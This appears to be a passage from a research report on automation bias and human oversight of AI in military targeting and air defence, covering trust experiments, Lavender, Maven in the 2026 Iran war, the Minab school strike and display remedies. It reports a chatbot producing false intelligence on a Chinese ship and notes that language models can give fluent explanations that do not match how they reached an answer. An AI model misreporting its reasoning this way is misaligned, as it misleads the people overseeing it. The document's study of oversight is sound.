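By this calculation, the trainees shot about seven of every ten people who were holding a camera. They clearly needed help, so it is hard to argue that the labels had no effect because the right decision was obvious. That explanation works better for the other series, with a gun and a phone, where accuracy was about 95% by the same calculation and the labels could hardly have improved it.

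The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect, because 81 people were too few to detect one reliably. On the camera clips, the margin of error is wide enough that correct labels might have raised accuracy from 29% to as much as 38%, an improvement that would matter to an army.

Dobos and colleagues offer two explanations for why the trainees ignored the labels. They had warned the trainees that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to disregard them altogether. People also tend to trust what they can see for themselves. Skitka's students had received a warning too, but they followed most of the wrong instructions. Checking the gauges took them away from other tasks, whereas the Australian trainees were already looking at the person they had to judge.

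A Patriot operator has no such view of the aircraft, so the Australian result is more relevant to a gunner with a camera than to a missile crew at a radar console.

### What senior officers say they trust

Paul Lushenko of the U.S. Army War College studied senior officers, who are more likely to decide which systems the military adopts than to operate them. Brookings' *Trust but verify* summarizes earlier studies of Australian and Korean soldiers as mostly describing the soldiers' attitudes without testing what caused them.

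In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges and published the results as *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). Each officer rated nine versions of a fictional war in which the U.S. Army used a new AI technology. The survey varied nine features at random, including the technology's purpose and precision, how much control people kept, and how many civilians died. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature changes the rating.

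On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems, 0.62 for the middle level and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) and protecting forces (0.66) than for strikes. They also trusted it more when people kept some control and when international rules governed its use. Lushenko argues that this contradicts claims that military personnel uncritically defer to machines.

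The officers trusted the most precise system only slightly more than the least precise one. The difference was 0.11, which is less than half a point on the five-point scale they used. They rated their trust in even the least precise system above the midpoint. A general trust rating can't show whether this was too much trust, because that depends on how often the system would be wrong.

The scenarios also gave the officers information that nobody has when deciding, such as the number of civilian deaths. The survey is therefore better evidence of what makes AI seem trustworthy in retrospect than of how closely an officer would check its next recommendation. In the Canadian rifle experiment, people's reliance on an aid rose and fell with their trust in it, so attitudes probably have some effect on behaviour. But people who say they distrust a system may still accept its advice when they are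 short of time and have no better information.

### Why the results clash with fears of rubber-stamping

According to Shereshevsky, legal and ethical scholars often assume that commanders will defer to AI so much that their approval becomes a rubber stamp. Press reports that Israeli officers approved some AI-generated targets in Gaza in as little as 20 seconds seemed to confirm this assumption. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

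The experiments are evidence against the simplest version of this fear, that soldiers will accept almost anything a machine recommends. Cadets rejected most wrong advice, Israeli personnel preferred a human source, and Australian trainees took little notice of the labels. Because these results come from different countries and tasks, it is less likely that one flawed design produced them all.

But the experiments may have encouraged people to be sceptical. About half of the AI advice at West Point and about half of the labels in the Australian clips were wrong. Participants who checked a few answers would quickly have learned to be careful, unlike a crew whose system is nearly always right. The cadets also had little time to become complacent, since they spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey.

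Participants in the scenarios also made one decision at a time, while many critics worry about the volume of targets. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day. At that pace, the system would generate about 18,000 a year. If reviewers wrongly approved 5% of recommendations in both cases, the number of mistakes per year would rise from 5 to about 900 without any increase in automation bias. In practice the error rate would probably rise too, because an officer who used to spend an hour on each target could not do that for 50 targets a day.

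Policy can also cause rubber-stamping. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures might tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer following such a procedure would approve bad recommendations even if he privately distrusted the machine, and an experiment that left him free to decide would not reveal the problem. A commander who demands more targets or criticises officers for being slow can cause the same problem, which such an experiment would also miss.

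The experiments and the reports from Gaza could both be right. The experiments suggest that soldiers do not automatically prefer a machine's judgement when they are free to choose, but the people described in the reports may not have had that freedom.

### From a survey to a crew under fire

Scenario surveys are better suited to planned strikes than to air defence, because delay carries different risks in each. An officer who doubts a planned strike can usually refuse or delay it at little risk to himself, while a mistaken approval could kill civilians. An air-defence crew that delays may be hit by the missile it is trying to identify. The same soldier could plausibly seem averse to algorithms when reviewing a planned strike and biased towards them in air defence.

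The Israeli participants were most wary when they expected a lot of collateral damage, but a missile crew may see no sign of that risk. The Tornado was wrongly labeled as a missile, so the crew that shot it down thought that firing was necessary and would kill nobody. They had no reason to feel the hesitation that expected civilian deaths produced in the survey.

Time pressure is easier to imitate than lethal stakes or long, quiet shifts, which neither the cadets nor the students in the laboratory faced. The cadets at West Point had limits of 7 and 10 seconds, close to the 10 seconds that the Iranian commander said his operator had before firing at PS752. The people tested also differ from those who operate the weapons. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with more experienced officers and with non-commissioned ones. That would help, since one of the two people at a Patriot's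 consoles is an enlisted soldier.

A better test for missile crews would use qualified operators in a realistic simulator during their normal training. The software would be right nearly all the time, but the researchers would plant a few wrong labels over several weeks. They would also include some threats that the software failed to flag, to test for omissions, and some correct labels that looked doubtful, to test for aversion. A second crew would face the same events without labels, to show whether the software had caused the errors. The U.S. Army's tests of new Patriot software have already produced mistaken attacks, so a cheaper first step would be to record what the operators looked at before each one.

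## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Israeli officers in Gaza and American officers in the 2026 war against Iran used decision-support systems under pressures that experiments leave out. They had orders to find many targets quickly, and their approvals led to real strikes. But the evidence is much weaker than in an experiment, because most of it comes from officers and officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, and neither country's armed forces have released the records that would confirm or refute their accounts.

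### Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli system that searches intelligence records for people likely to belong to Hamas. In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published the accounts of six unnamed intelligence officers. The main claims, as summarised in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), were that early in the war personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices, even though it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. One officer said each target received about 20 seconds of review, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

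At that speed, one officer could approve 1,440 people in an eight-hour shift. If a tenth of the names were wrong and the check caught none of them, 144 of those people would be on the list by mistake. The check would remove a woman, but not a man whose records resembled a militant's.

The Israeli military denied the account. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. This requirement does not show how long analysts spent on each examination.

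Citing 2024 reporting by Dwoskin, Kahn and colleagues also say the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide is "likely incorrect", and they think Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

A confidence threshold can matter more than the software's quality. In an invented example, a strict threshold produces 1,000 names, of which 50 are wrong. A looser one produces 3,000 names, of which 300 are wrong. The overall error rate rises from 5% to 10%, but the names that the commander added are worse than either figure suggests:

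share of added names that are wrong = (300 − 50) ÷ (3,000 − 1,000) = 12.5%

The software and the people reviewing its output are the same in both cases. The commander has chosen to accept 250 more mistakes to get 1,750 more correct names.

Command policy is the best-supported explanation for Lavender's errors, because it fits both the anonymous officers' account and the later reporting. Someone senior decided that a list with known errors was good enough to use. The evidence for automation bias is weaker. Pressure to approve hundreds of names could also explain the 20-second checks, and Israeli personnel in the survey experiments preferred human sources. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many of the wrong names reviewers removed, but nobody has published that figure.

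### Maven and the first day of the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, which runs on software from the American company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and uses image recognition to help find targets. Before the war, according to Kahn and colleagues, an American corps with 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff in Iraq in 2003.

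The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command, said publicly in March that "advanced AI tools" let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react."

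The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven, with Anthropic's language model Claude built into it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, about as many as the military struck. We can't calculate from these two figures how often people approved Maven's recommendations, because both are rounded and planners may have dropped some suggestions and added targets of their own. If the military struck the same targets that Maven suggested, people rejected almost none of them.

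Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He thinks the time operators have to check each one is "exceedingly small". However, he spoke as an outside expert and gave no measured review times.

### What 1,000 targets a day means for reviewers

The number of targets struck in a day does not by itself determine how long anyone had to check them.

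time per target = number of teams × 24 hours ÷ number of targets

One team reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours has 86 seconds for each, while twenty teams splitting the same list have about 29 minutes. With 500 targets, the single team would still have less than three minutes for each, so reviewers in a slower campaign could have much less time per target than those in a faster campaign with more teams.

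The calculation also assumes that people review targets on the day of the strike, but a military that plans its opening attack can start earlier. One team working eight hours a day for 30 days would have about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, even if all the strikes took place within a day. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed targets before the war, so 86 seconds is an illustration, not an estimate of the actual review time per target.

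The staff cuts Maven allows could matter more than its speed. If 20 people worked around the clock on 1,000 targets in 24 hours, each target would get 29 minutes of staff time. With 2,000 people, each would get 48 hours. These are upper limits, since people have to sleep and most of the staff in 2003 were not reviewing targets. Still, a commander who uses the software to do the same work with fewer people loses people who might have noticed a mistake.

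More reviewers help only if they can find errors that the others miss. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 targets are wrong, and longer reviews catch more of these errors. The figures below are invented.

| Arrangement | Time per review | Errors missed in each review | Wrong targets left (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team | 86 seconds | 80% | 8 |
| Twenty teams, one review per target | 29 minutes | 40% | 4 |
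| Twenty teams, two independent reviews per target | 14 minutes | 50% | 2.5 |
| Twenty teams, two reviews that miss the same errors | 14 minutes | 50% | 5 |
| Twenty teams, all relying on the record that contains the error | 29 minutes | 100% | 10 |

Two independent reviews are better than one review that is twice as long, even though each is more rushed. But if the second team repeats the first team's mistakes, the military would do better to give one team all 29 minutes. If the error is in a record that every team treats as true, adding time or people does not help.

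Eli Talbert, a U.S. Army Reserve officer and data scientist, recommends that the person who finds a target with AI should not be the one who authorises the attack. But in *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) also warns that separating these roles may not be enough, because the software determines which possibilities the commander sees. If it marks a building as a military site without showing that it could be a school, the commander cannot weigh the two possibilities.

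Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, which he defines as giving too much weight to one of several visible options. The usual definition also covers missing something because the system did not flag it, so the two overlap when a reviewer could have found the missing possibility but did not look. If the reviewer had no way to find it, the failure lies in the system or its data.

### The school in Minab

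On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from about 150 to 180.

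The school stood on the same block as buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards (Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*). President Trump at first blamed Iran, but by 11 March unnamed officials had told several news organisations that a preliminary military inquiry pointed to the United States. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) cites one such official. In WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*, an official and a second person briefed on the findings blamed target coordinates based on outdated data. The Washington Post (2026) interviewed more than a dozen people and also reported a probable intelligence error on the target list.

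This agreement is good evidence of what the preliminary inquiry found, but weaker evidence that its findings were correct, because much of the reporting comes from people who were briefed on them.

#### The note that nobody received

The Los Angeles Times, as relayed by The Decoder, gives the most detailed account of the data. The United States had once classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the information never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but no one corrected the database. The New York Times reported that the images they used were seven years old.

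The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its replacement is years late, and in 2020 a government auditor pointed out long-standing deficiencies. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees both systems, did not directly address these problems when Bloomberg asked but referred to the thorough work of its analysts.

O'Connor writes that media reports citing officials also blamed "ignored warnings". That description does not fit the 2019 note if it never reached the people choosing targets. Dismissing a warning is bad judgement, but a commander who never received it may have had no reason to doubt the record. Somebody may have seen other warnings, but the published accounts of the note do not establish this.

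#### Who checked the target

Under American doctrine, a commander decides whether to strike and must distinguish civilian from military objects. A further check of the underlying intelligence, called target vetting, is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is still unclear whether Central Command requested vetting for this target. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting was a neglected career and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill posts.

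Militaries also keep no-strike lists of places they must not attack. A former Pentagon employee told TribLIVE that these lists were known to be out of date, and that work on updating them stopped after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office responsible for it. A Central Command spokesman denied that the command had only one person on this work, but would not give details because of the investigation.

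#### What Maven contributed

According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. This is the most direct evidence linking the software to the strike, but it comes from press reporting about an unpublished inquiry.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation from September. Officials involved in the inquiry into the strike told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI had all contributed to it. The headline overstates their account, because AI was one of four factors they named and the Pentagon had announced no conclusion.

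Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), though the company has an obvious interest in avoiding blame. It has since changed Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. The change is not an admission of fault, since a company may add a safeguard after an accident that its product did not cause.

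Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). In October, retired general David Petraeus also said he believed a human had made the final decision, but neither statement shows how carefully anyone checked the target.

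The bad data is the best-supported cause. If the target database listed the school as a naval facility, planners working without Maven could have chosen it too. Such errors were possible before the military used AI on this scale. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

Maven may still have made the strike more likely. If the software did in minutes what used to take analysts hours, it may have removed the stage at which somebody would have looked at a recent image. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up this type of error if it simply copied current military tasks. The officials' reference to over-reliance fits that explanation. It could mean that operators trusted a label they had time to check, which would be automation bias, or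 that commanders gave them too many targets to check, which would be a failure of command policy.

#### The unpublished findings

The Pentagon could probably settle much of this by releasing the findings of its investigation into the school strike. Cooper said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that the inquiry had been all but finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon had still not released it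 by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

The interviews with service members who took part in the strike would be especially useful if they covered what Maven displayed, whether anyone asked for vetting, and how many other targets the same people were reviewing.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war, an American intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to board the ship. The report was false, and AI had helped to produce it, according to four anonymous sources in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

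*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) recounts how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepted signals and produced a wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

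Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the intelligence more closely and called off the operation. One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". Nobody has said publicly what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command did not immediately respond either. The other articles on the incident all rely on CNN, so they do not independently confirm its account.

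If the account is accurate, the software made a mistake and the analyst accepted it, which is an error of commission. Keating considers the incident close to a textbook example of automation bias. That description probably fits the analyst, who seems to have had access to the intelligence and faced no incoming missile that would have forced a quick decision. But CNN's account is not detailed enough to show whether the chatbot misread good data or accurately repeated a bad source.

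The commanders who received the report apparently thought they were reading an analyst's work in a familiar format, so they had no particular reason to check it for errors typical of a chatbot. They relied too much on the report without knowingly relying on a machine. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford University researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see its sources.

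The military had no single standard for checking AI-generated intelligence, so command policy probably contributed too. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. The sources did not say how many errors there had been, or how many AI-assisted reports had been correct.

Human review also worked in this case, though late. The officials who stopped the operation went back to the original intelligence, while the finished report showed only the chatbot's conclusion. They also had time, because a boarding takes hours to prepare and commanders can call it off at any point before it begins, whereas a missile strike cannot be reversed after impact.

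### Errors that nobody counts

The public knows about Minab because so many children died there, and less deadly mistakes may have gone unreported. The error rate among the first day's 1,000 targets was 0.1% if the school was the only wrong target, and 1% if there were nine others. No published count allows outsiders to determine the actual rate or compare it with the rate in earlier wars without Maven.

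Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the decision afterwards, rather than whether a human or a machine makes it. As with air-defence encounters, checking a random sample of struck sites would be enough, if people who had no part in choosing the targets established what each site had really been. If they checked 300 sites and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or about 130 of the 13,000 targets struck in the first month.

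## Remedies in the machine and its interface

Several crews in these accidents lacked information that their equipment held, or had it in a form they could not use in time. Engineers can change what the software shows and when it waits for a person, and one change reaches every crew that uses the system. But Hawley warns that there are few firm rules for fitting people and automation together. Designers usually have to build a prototype and watch expert operators use it, which the Pentagon tends to do late.

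### The displays the Navy tested after Vincennes

The U.S. Navy started its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme (TADMUS) in response to the shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes one of the programme's products, a prototype screen for a ship's captain and tactical action officer, who together decide whether to fire.

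The researchers first studied how such officers decide. The officers used about 87% of the information they exchanged while assessing a situation to match events to something familiar, and 12% to build a story that would explain the events. In simulator tests with existing equipment, experienced officers made errors much like those on Vincennes, so the Vincennes crew was probably not unusually careless. The officers in the tests confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and kept their first view of a threat despite new information.

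The prototype mostly rearranged data the ship already had. Its designers avoided filtering the data heavily and left the decisions to the officers. One panel plotted a track's altitude against its distance from the ship and showed its history, so an officer could see a climb without remembering any numbers. Another showed the planned responses on a timeline. A third listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, along with the assumptions an officer had to make to accept it.

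Eight expert teams each ran two simulated peacekeeping missions with the prototype beside their usual displays and two with the usual displays alone. The missions packed many ambiguous aircraft into a short time.

| Measure | Result with the prototype |
|---|---|
| Critical tracks identified early and midway | Significantly more |
| Critical tracks identified late | About the same |
| Defensive actions taken in time | Significantly more |
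| Warnings sent and tracks illuminated with radar | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Significantly fewer |
| Share of talk that concerned critical tracks | No significant difference |

The content of the officers' questions helps to explain the gains. With the prototype, they asked less often about speed, altitude and IFF, which it displayed, but just as often about where a track was or how it had responded to a warning, which it did not. If the gains had come only from officers trying harder with a new screen, all these questions should have become rarer.

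Morrison and colleagues could not show which panel helped because they lacked the resources to test the panels separately. Some results are also less certain than they look. For example, the drop in sensor-data messages has a test statistic of 2.16, just above the significance threshold of 2.13 for 16 independent pairs of runs. But the runs came from only eight teams, so the pairs may not be independent, and the threshold for eight pairs is 2.36.

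The published results do not include how often teams attacked friendly or neutral aircraft. Officers thought the evidence panel would help them avoid such attacks, but that is an opinion. The test supports the claim that better displays help crews notice threats and defend themselves sooner, but the crew of Vincennes also needed help recognizing that an aircraft was not a threat.

### Points where a crew can steer an engagement

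Patriot crews had a different problem, because in automatic mode they had little to decide even if they understood the situation. Hawley uses the term "decision leverage points" for places where operators can influence the engagement logic while it runs. In Armed Forces Journal, he identifies loss of effective control as Patriot's main human-performance shortfall, meaning that operators no longer ultimately decided whether to shoot.

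Patriot already had a few points where the crew could intervene, including the hold command and the optional review period before automatic fire. More selective ones would let the crew intervene in doubtful engagements without approving every shot. For instance, the software might fire automatically only on tracks that had kept the same classification for ten seconds, and require the operator's approval for the others. That rule might have saved the Tornado, since the RAF board thought the software would have reclassified the jet after a short delay.

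The ten-second rule would reduce the time available to intercept real missiles. In the earlier example of a ballistic missile 100 kilometres away, the crew had 47 seconds to launch an interceptor, and the rule would use about a fifth of that time. If a missile were first detected at 40 kilometres, the crew would have less than seven seconds, so the rule would prevent an interception.

The best controlled evidence comes from the experiment where pilots who made the final decision to release a weapon responded faster on a separate monitoring task than pilots under full automation. This suggests that making the final decision keeps people engaged, but the experiment did not test whether they identified targets better. Hawley bases his argument on the 2003 shootdowns and his long experience with Patriot. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues note that little is known about how air-defence operators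 exercise supervisory control, so designers would partly be guessing where crews could use more leverage points.

Each new leverage point also gives crews something else to misunderstand. Putting the launchers on standby in 2003 created one, but the tactical director did not realise what the order "ready" would do.

### Showing what the next command will do

A display could have corrected that mistake by showing the mode together with its consequence. Next to the launcher control, the software could have shown that the battery was in automatic mode, that one track was waiting, and that a missile would launch as soon as a launcher became ready. If it had shown only the word "automatic", the director would have had to work out the consequence.

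The battalion command post, where the director was, also needed a display that showed each battery's mode beside its launcher status. A warning on a battery's screen would have reached only that battery's operators, who might have assumed that the director wanted to fire.

Engineers could instead change the software so that returning a launcher to ready always puts the battery in semi-automatic mode. With that change, the order would have done what the director expected. But a crew facing a real missile would need an extra step to restore automatic fire, and might forget it.

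Officers in TADMUS kept asking about the status of tracks when the screen did not show it, so they would probably use a display that did. However, TADMUS did not test a mode display, and its results are weaker evidence about someone in the director's position, who may not have realised there was anything to ask. A warning would have to appear without a request, and only when a launch would follow. If the software required confirmation at every routine change of launcher status, operators would soon confirm without reading.

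### Showing whether IFF and datalinks work

The watch team on Gettysburg needed to know that IFF was failing, but a green or red status lamp might not have shown it. The investigation quoted by TWZ lists old replies that stayed on the screen, encrypted replies that did not appear, and replies that the software failed to match to shared tracks. A receiver could have power and pass a simple self-test during any of these failures.

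A better indicator would show how many friendly aircraft answer queries. The software could test this on aircraft that the crew already knew to be friendly, such as jets that had just left the carrier. Suppose that ten friendly jets are in the air for every hostile missile, as in the earlier example, and the indicator shows that only half of known friendly aircraft are answering.

chance that a silent track is hostile = 1 ÷ (1 + 10 × 0.5) ≈ 17%

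A crew who believed that 99% of friendly jets would answer would put the chance at 91%.

In the controlled Canadian rifle experiments, people relied on the identification aid more appropriately when the display showed its reliability. The experimenters set that reliability themselves, but a ship has to estimate it from a few replies. If nine of ten known jets answer, the 95% confidence interval for the true reply rate runs from about 55% to almost 100%. The chance that a silent track is hostile could then range from about 18% to 98%. The display would have to show this range, or the crew might trust the indicator too much.

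The method also needs an independent way to recognise friends, which is harder when Link 16 is also down. It would not have revealed the fault aboard the Tornado, because other aircraft were answering normally. A notice that their equipment had no Mode 1 codes would have helped that Patriot crew more.

More broadly, Bainbridge thought that automatic systems should signal clearly when they are drifting towards failure, a principle that Hawley and colleagues repeat. Engineers often admire people for getting worse gradually, but she thought automatic systems should not imitate this because a slow decline is hard to notice. By this principle, an IFF system that is losing replies should alert the crew even while it still identifies most aircraft.

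### Confidence figures and source data

Even when the equipment works properly, its classification of a track can be uncertain. Patriot's software reduced many pieces of evidence to a single label, such as "hostile", which did not show the crew how close the decision had been. A confidence display would add a number or colour to show how certain the classification is. The number is calibrated if, for example, about 95% of the tracks shown as 95% likely to be missiles are missiles.

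A display calibrated in one place can be miscalibrated in another, where missiles make up a different share of tracks. Suppose engineers calibrate a display in tests where half the tracks are missiles, and it shows a 95% chance that a track is a missile, or odds of 19 to 1. In Iraq in 2003, friendly flights outnumbered hostile missiles by about 4,000 to 1, so the same 95% would be far too high there.

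odds that the track is a missile = 19 × (1 ÷ 4,000) ≈ 0.005, or a chance of about 0.5%

The sensor evidence is as strong as it was in the tests, but the displayed confidence is wrong by a factor of almost 200. Engineers could let crews enter the expected traffic, but an error in that estimate would distort every figure on the screen.

A confidence figure can also reproduce an error in the software. The Tornado matched criteria that were far too broad, so a figure based on them might have been high. The Canadian result does not show whether such figures help, because participants saw the aid's general reliability, not a separate estimate for each target. The TADMUS prototype came closer to such an estimate, with a panel of coloured squares that showed how well a track matched known threats. Officers did not like the panel or use it as intended, and the designers dropped it.

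Showing the source data avoids some of these problems because the crew can see what the label depends on. If the Patriot screen had listed the missing IFF reply among the reasons for the missile classification, the crew would have known that their own query only repeated a test the system had already counted. The equivalent in targeting is to show the age of each image and the origin of each claim. Seeing that the image of the school in Minab was seven years old would have given planners a reason to ask for a new image.

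Experiments give this approach moderate support. In Crocoll and Coury's study, errors by the aid did the least harm to participants who received information without a recommendation. But military personnel who compared two missile-planning displays thought the more detailed one created too much work. Officers in the TADMUS test looked mostly at the panels they could read at a glance, and valued the evidence panel when data conflicted and they had time. Designers could therefore show one or two decisive facts next to the label and make the rest available with one touch.

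### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

Besides showing source data, an interface can explain why the machine reached its conclusion. Patriot's software could do this fairly easily by listing how many points each sign had added or removed under its scoring rules. An early Air Force program reviewed simulated air intercepts after the flight, compared each of the pilot's manoeuvres with the tactics manual and displayed the relevant rule on request. Hawley and colleagues, who describe the program, thought that similar help during an engagement was still at an early stage.

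Explanations are harder to rely on when the software is a language model, because it can write a convincing reason that does not match how it produced its answer. An analyst who asked a chatbot why it had reported that a ship carried nuclear components might have received a fluent justification for the same wrong answer.

The controlled experiments measured different things. In the *Calibrating Reliance* experiment, greater transparency improved people's use of automated advice. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed officers' preference for human sources, but this does not show whether they got better at rejecting bad strikes. The invented figures below show why the difference matters. Of 100 recommended strikes, 90 are justified and 10 are not.

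| | Justified strikes approved (of 90) | Unjustified strikes approved (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72 | 4 | 78 |
| Explanation that persuades | 81 | 7 | 84 |
| Explanation that helps officers check | 81 | 2 | 89 |

The persuasive explanation improves overall accuracy but also raises the number of unjustified strikes from four to seven. Testers who measured only overall accuracy, or only how much officers trusted the system, would consider it a success. To detect the increase in unjustified strikes, they have to include bad recommendations with explanations as polished as those for good ones, and report the results for good and bad recommendations separately.

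### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Designers can keep a label or explanation from steering an operator's judgement by hiding it until the operator has decided. The operator would see a track's speed, altitude and route, record a judgement, and only then see the software's label. A disagreement would prompt a further check. The procedure is meant to reduce automation bias, and it also records how often the operator would have caught the machine's errors alone.

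In the aircraft-recognition experiments by Horowitz, Kahn and their colleagues, participants gave an answer before they saw any advice. When the advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer in about 8% of trials, compared with 18% for civilians. Skitka's students, who saw the aid's instructions straight away, followed about 65% of the wrong ones. This gap would be expected if answering first reduces reliance on wrong advice, but the tasks and participants were very different. In some trials, the cadets also could not switch to the wrong answer because they had already given it.

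Judging first does not completely remove the influence of advice. The pathology experts had estimated every image alone at least two weeks earlier, yet they gave up correct judgements for wrong AI estimates at a rate of about 7%. None of these experiments randomly assigned some people to judge first and others to see the advice first, which is the comparison a designer would need.

In a weapon system, an operator has no time to judge every track, so the software would prompt the operator only about those it was ready to engage. The prompt itself would then reveal that the software had classified the track as hostile. Mixing in tracks classified as friendly could conceal this, but adding one for each suspected threat would double the operator's work.

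The operator would also be relying on the machine's data. If the label on a false missile track were hidden, the operator would still see a track with the speed and path of a missile. An operator of the misaligned Tor near Tehran who judged first would have used the same wrong direction. Judging first works best when the operator has separate evidence, such as a camera image or a recent photograph of a building, so it suits planned strikes better than missile defence.

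### Shifting work as the load changes

The right amount of human involvement also varies from hour to hour. Adaptive automation gives the machine more work when a large raid overloads the operator, and returns some of it during a long, quiet watch to keep the operator from becoming passive. Hawley and colleagues cite Neville Moray's view that designers should not permanently divide the work between people and machines, because lists of what each does best go out of date as technology improves.

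Patriot's two modes let an operator hand an engagement to the software and take it back, which Sheridan calls trading control. He contrasts it with sharing control, in which the human and the machine handle different parts of the job at the same time. A system that shared control might engage ballistic missiles by itself while the operator decided whether to engage aircraft, provided it could tell the two kinds of target apart.

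Either the operator or the software has to decide when to switch between semi-automatic and automatic modes. An overloaded operator may not think to switch. If the software switches by itself, the crew may not notice and may suffer the mode confusion that better displays were supposed to prevent. If the software switched to automatic whenever there were at least eight tracks, a raid that varied between seven and nine would make it switch back and forth. Engineers could prevent this by having it switch to automatic at ten tracks and return to semi-automatic at five, but then the mode at seven tracks would depend on whether the number had been rising or falling.

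Returning control to the operator after a raid is riskier than handing it to the software. Many friendly jets may be flying home, and the operator has just spent several minutes watching the software work. Like the crew near Cali, he may need minutes to work out what is happening. An adaptive system would have to return control gradually, for example by asking him to confirm a few labels before letting him decide whether to fire.

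The 1993 experiment on complacency offers indirect support, since people caught more failures of a routine when its reliability kept changing. But the division of work did not change. A direct test would have crews face the same raids with an adaptive system and with each fixed mode, and count their errors in the first minute after every switch.

### The repairs to Aegis and Maven

After the Gettysburg shootdown, the Navy began a wide-ranging retraining effort and worked to correct Aegis itself. A Navy officer told reporters that, after more than 30 of its warships took part in sustained operations, the Navy had found several Aegis software faults that posed risks to crews in combat. The IFF fault was "not just a cruiser issue", and engineers were working to correct it across the fleet. By the time of the briefing, the Navy had spent over $55 million on Aegis deficiencies.

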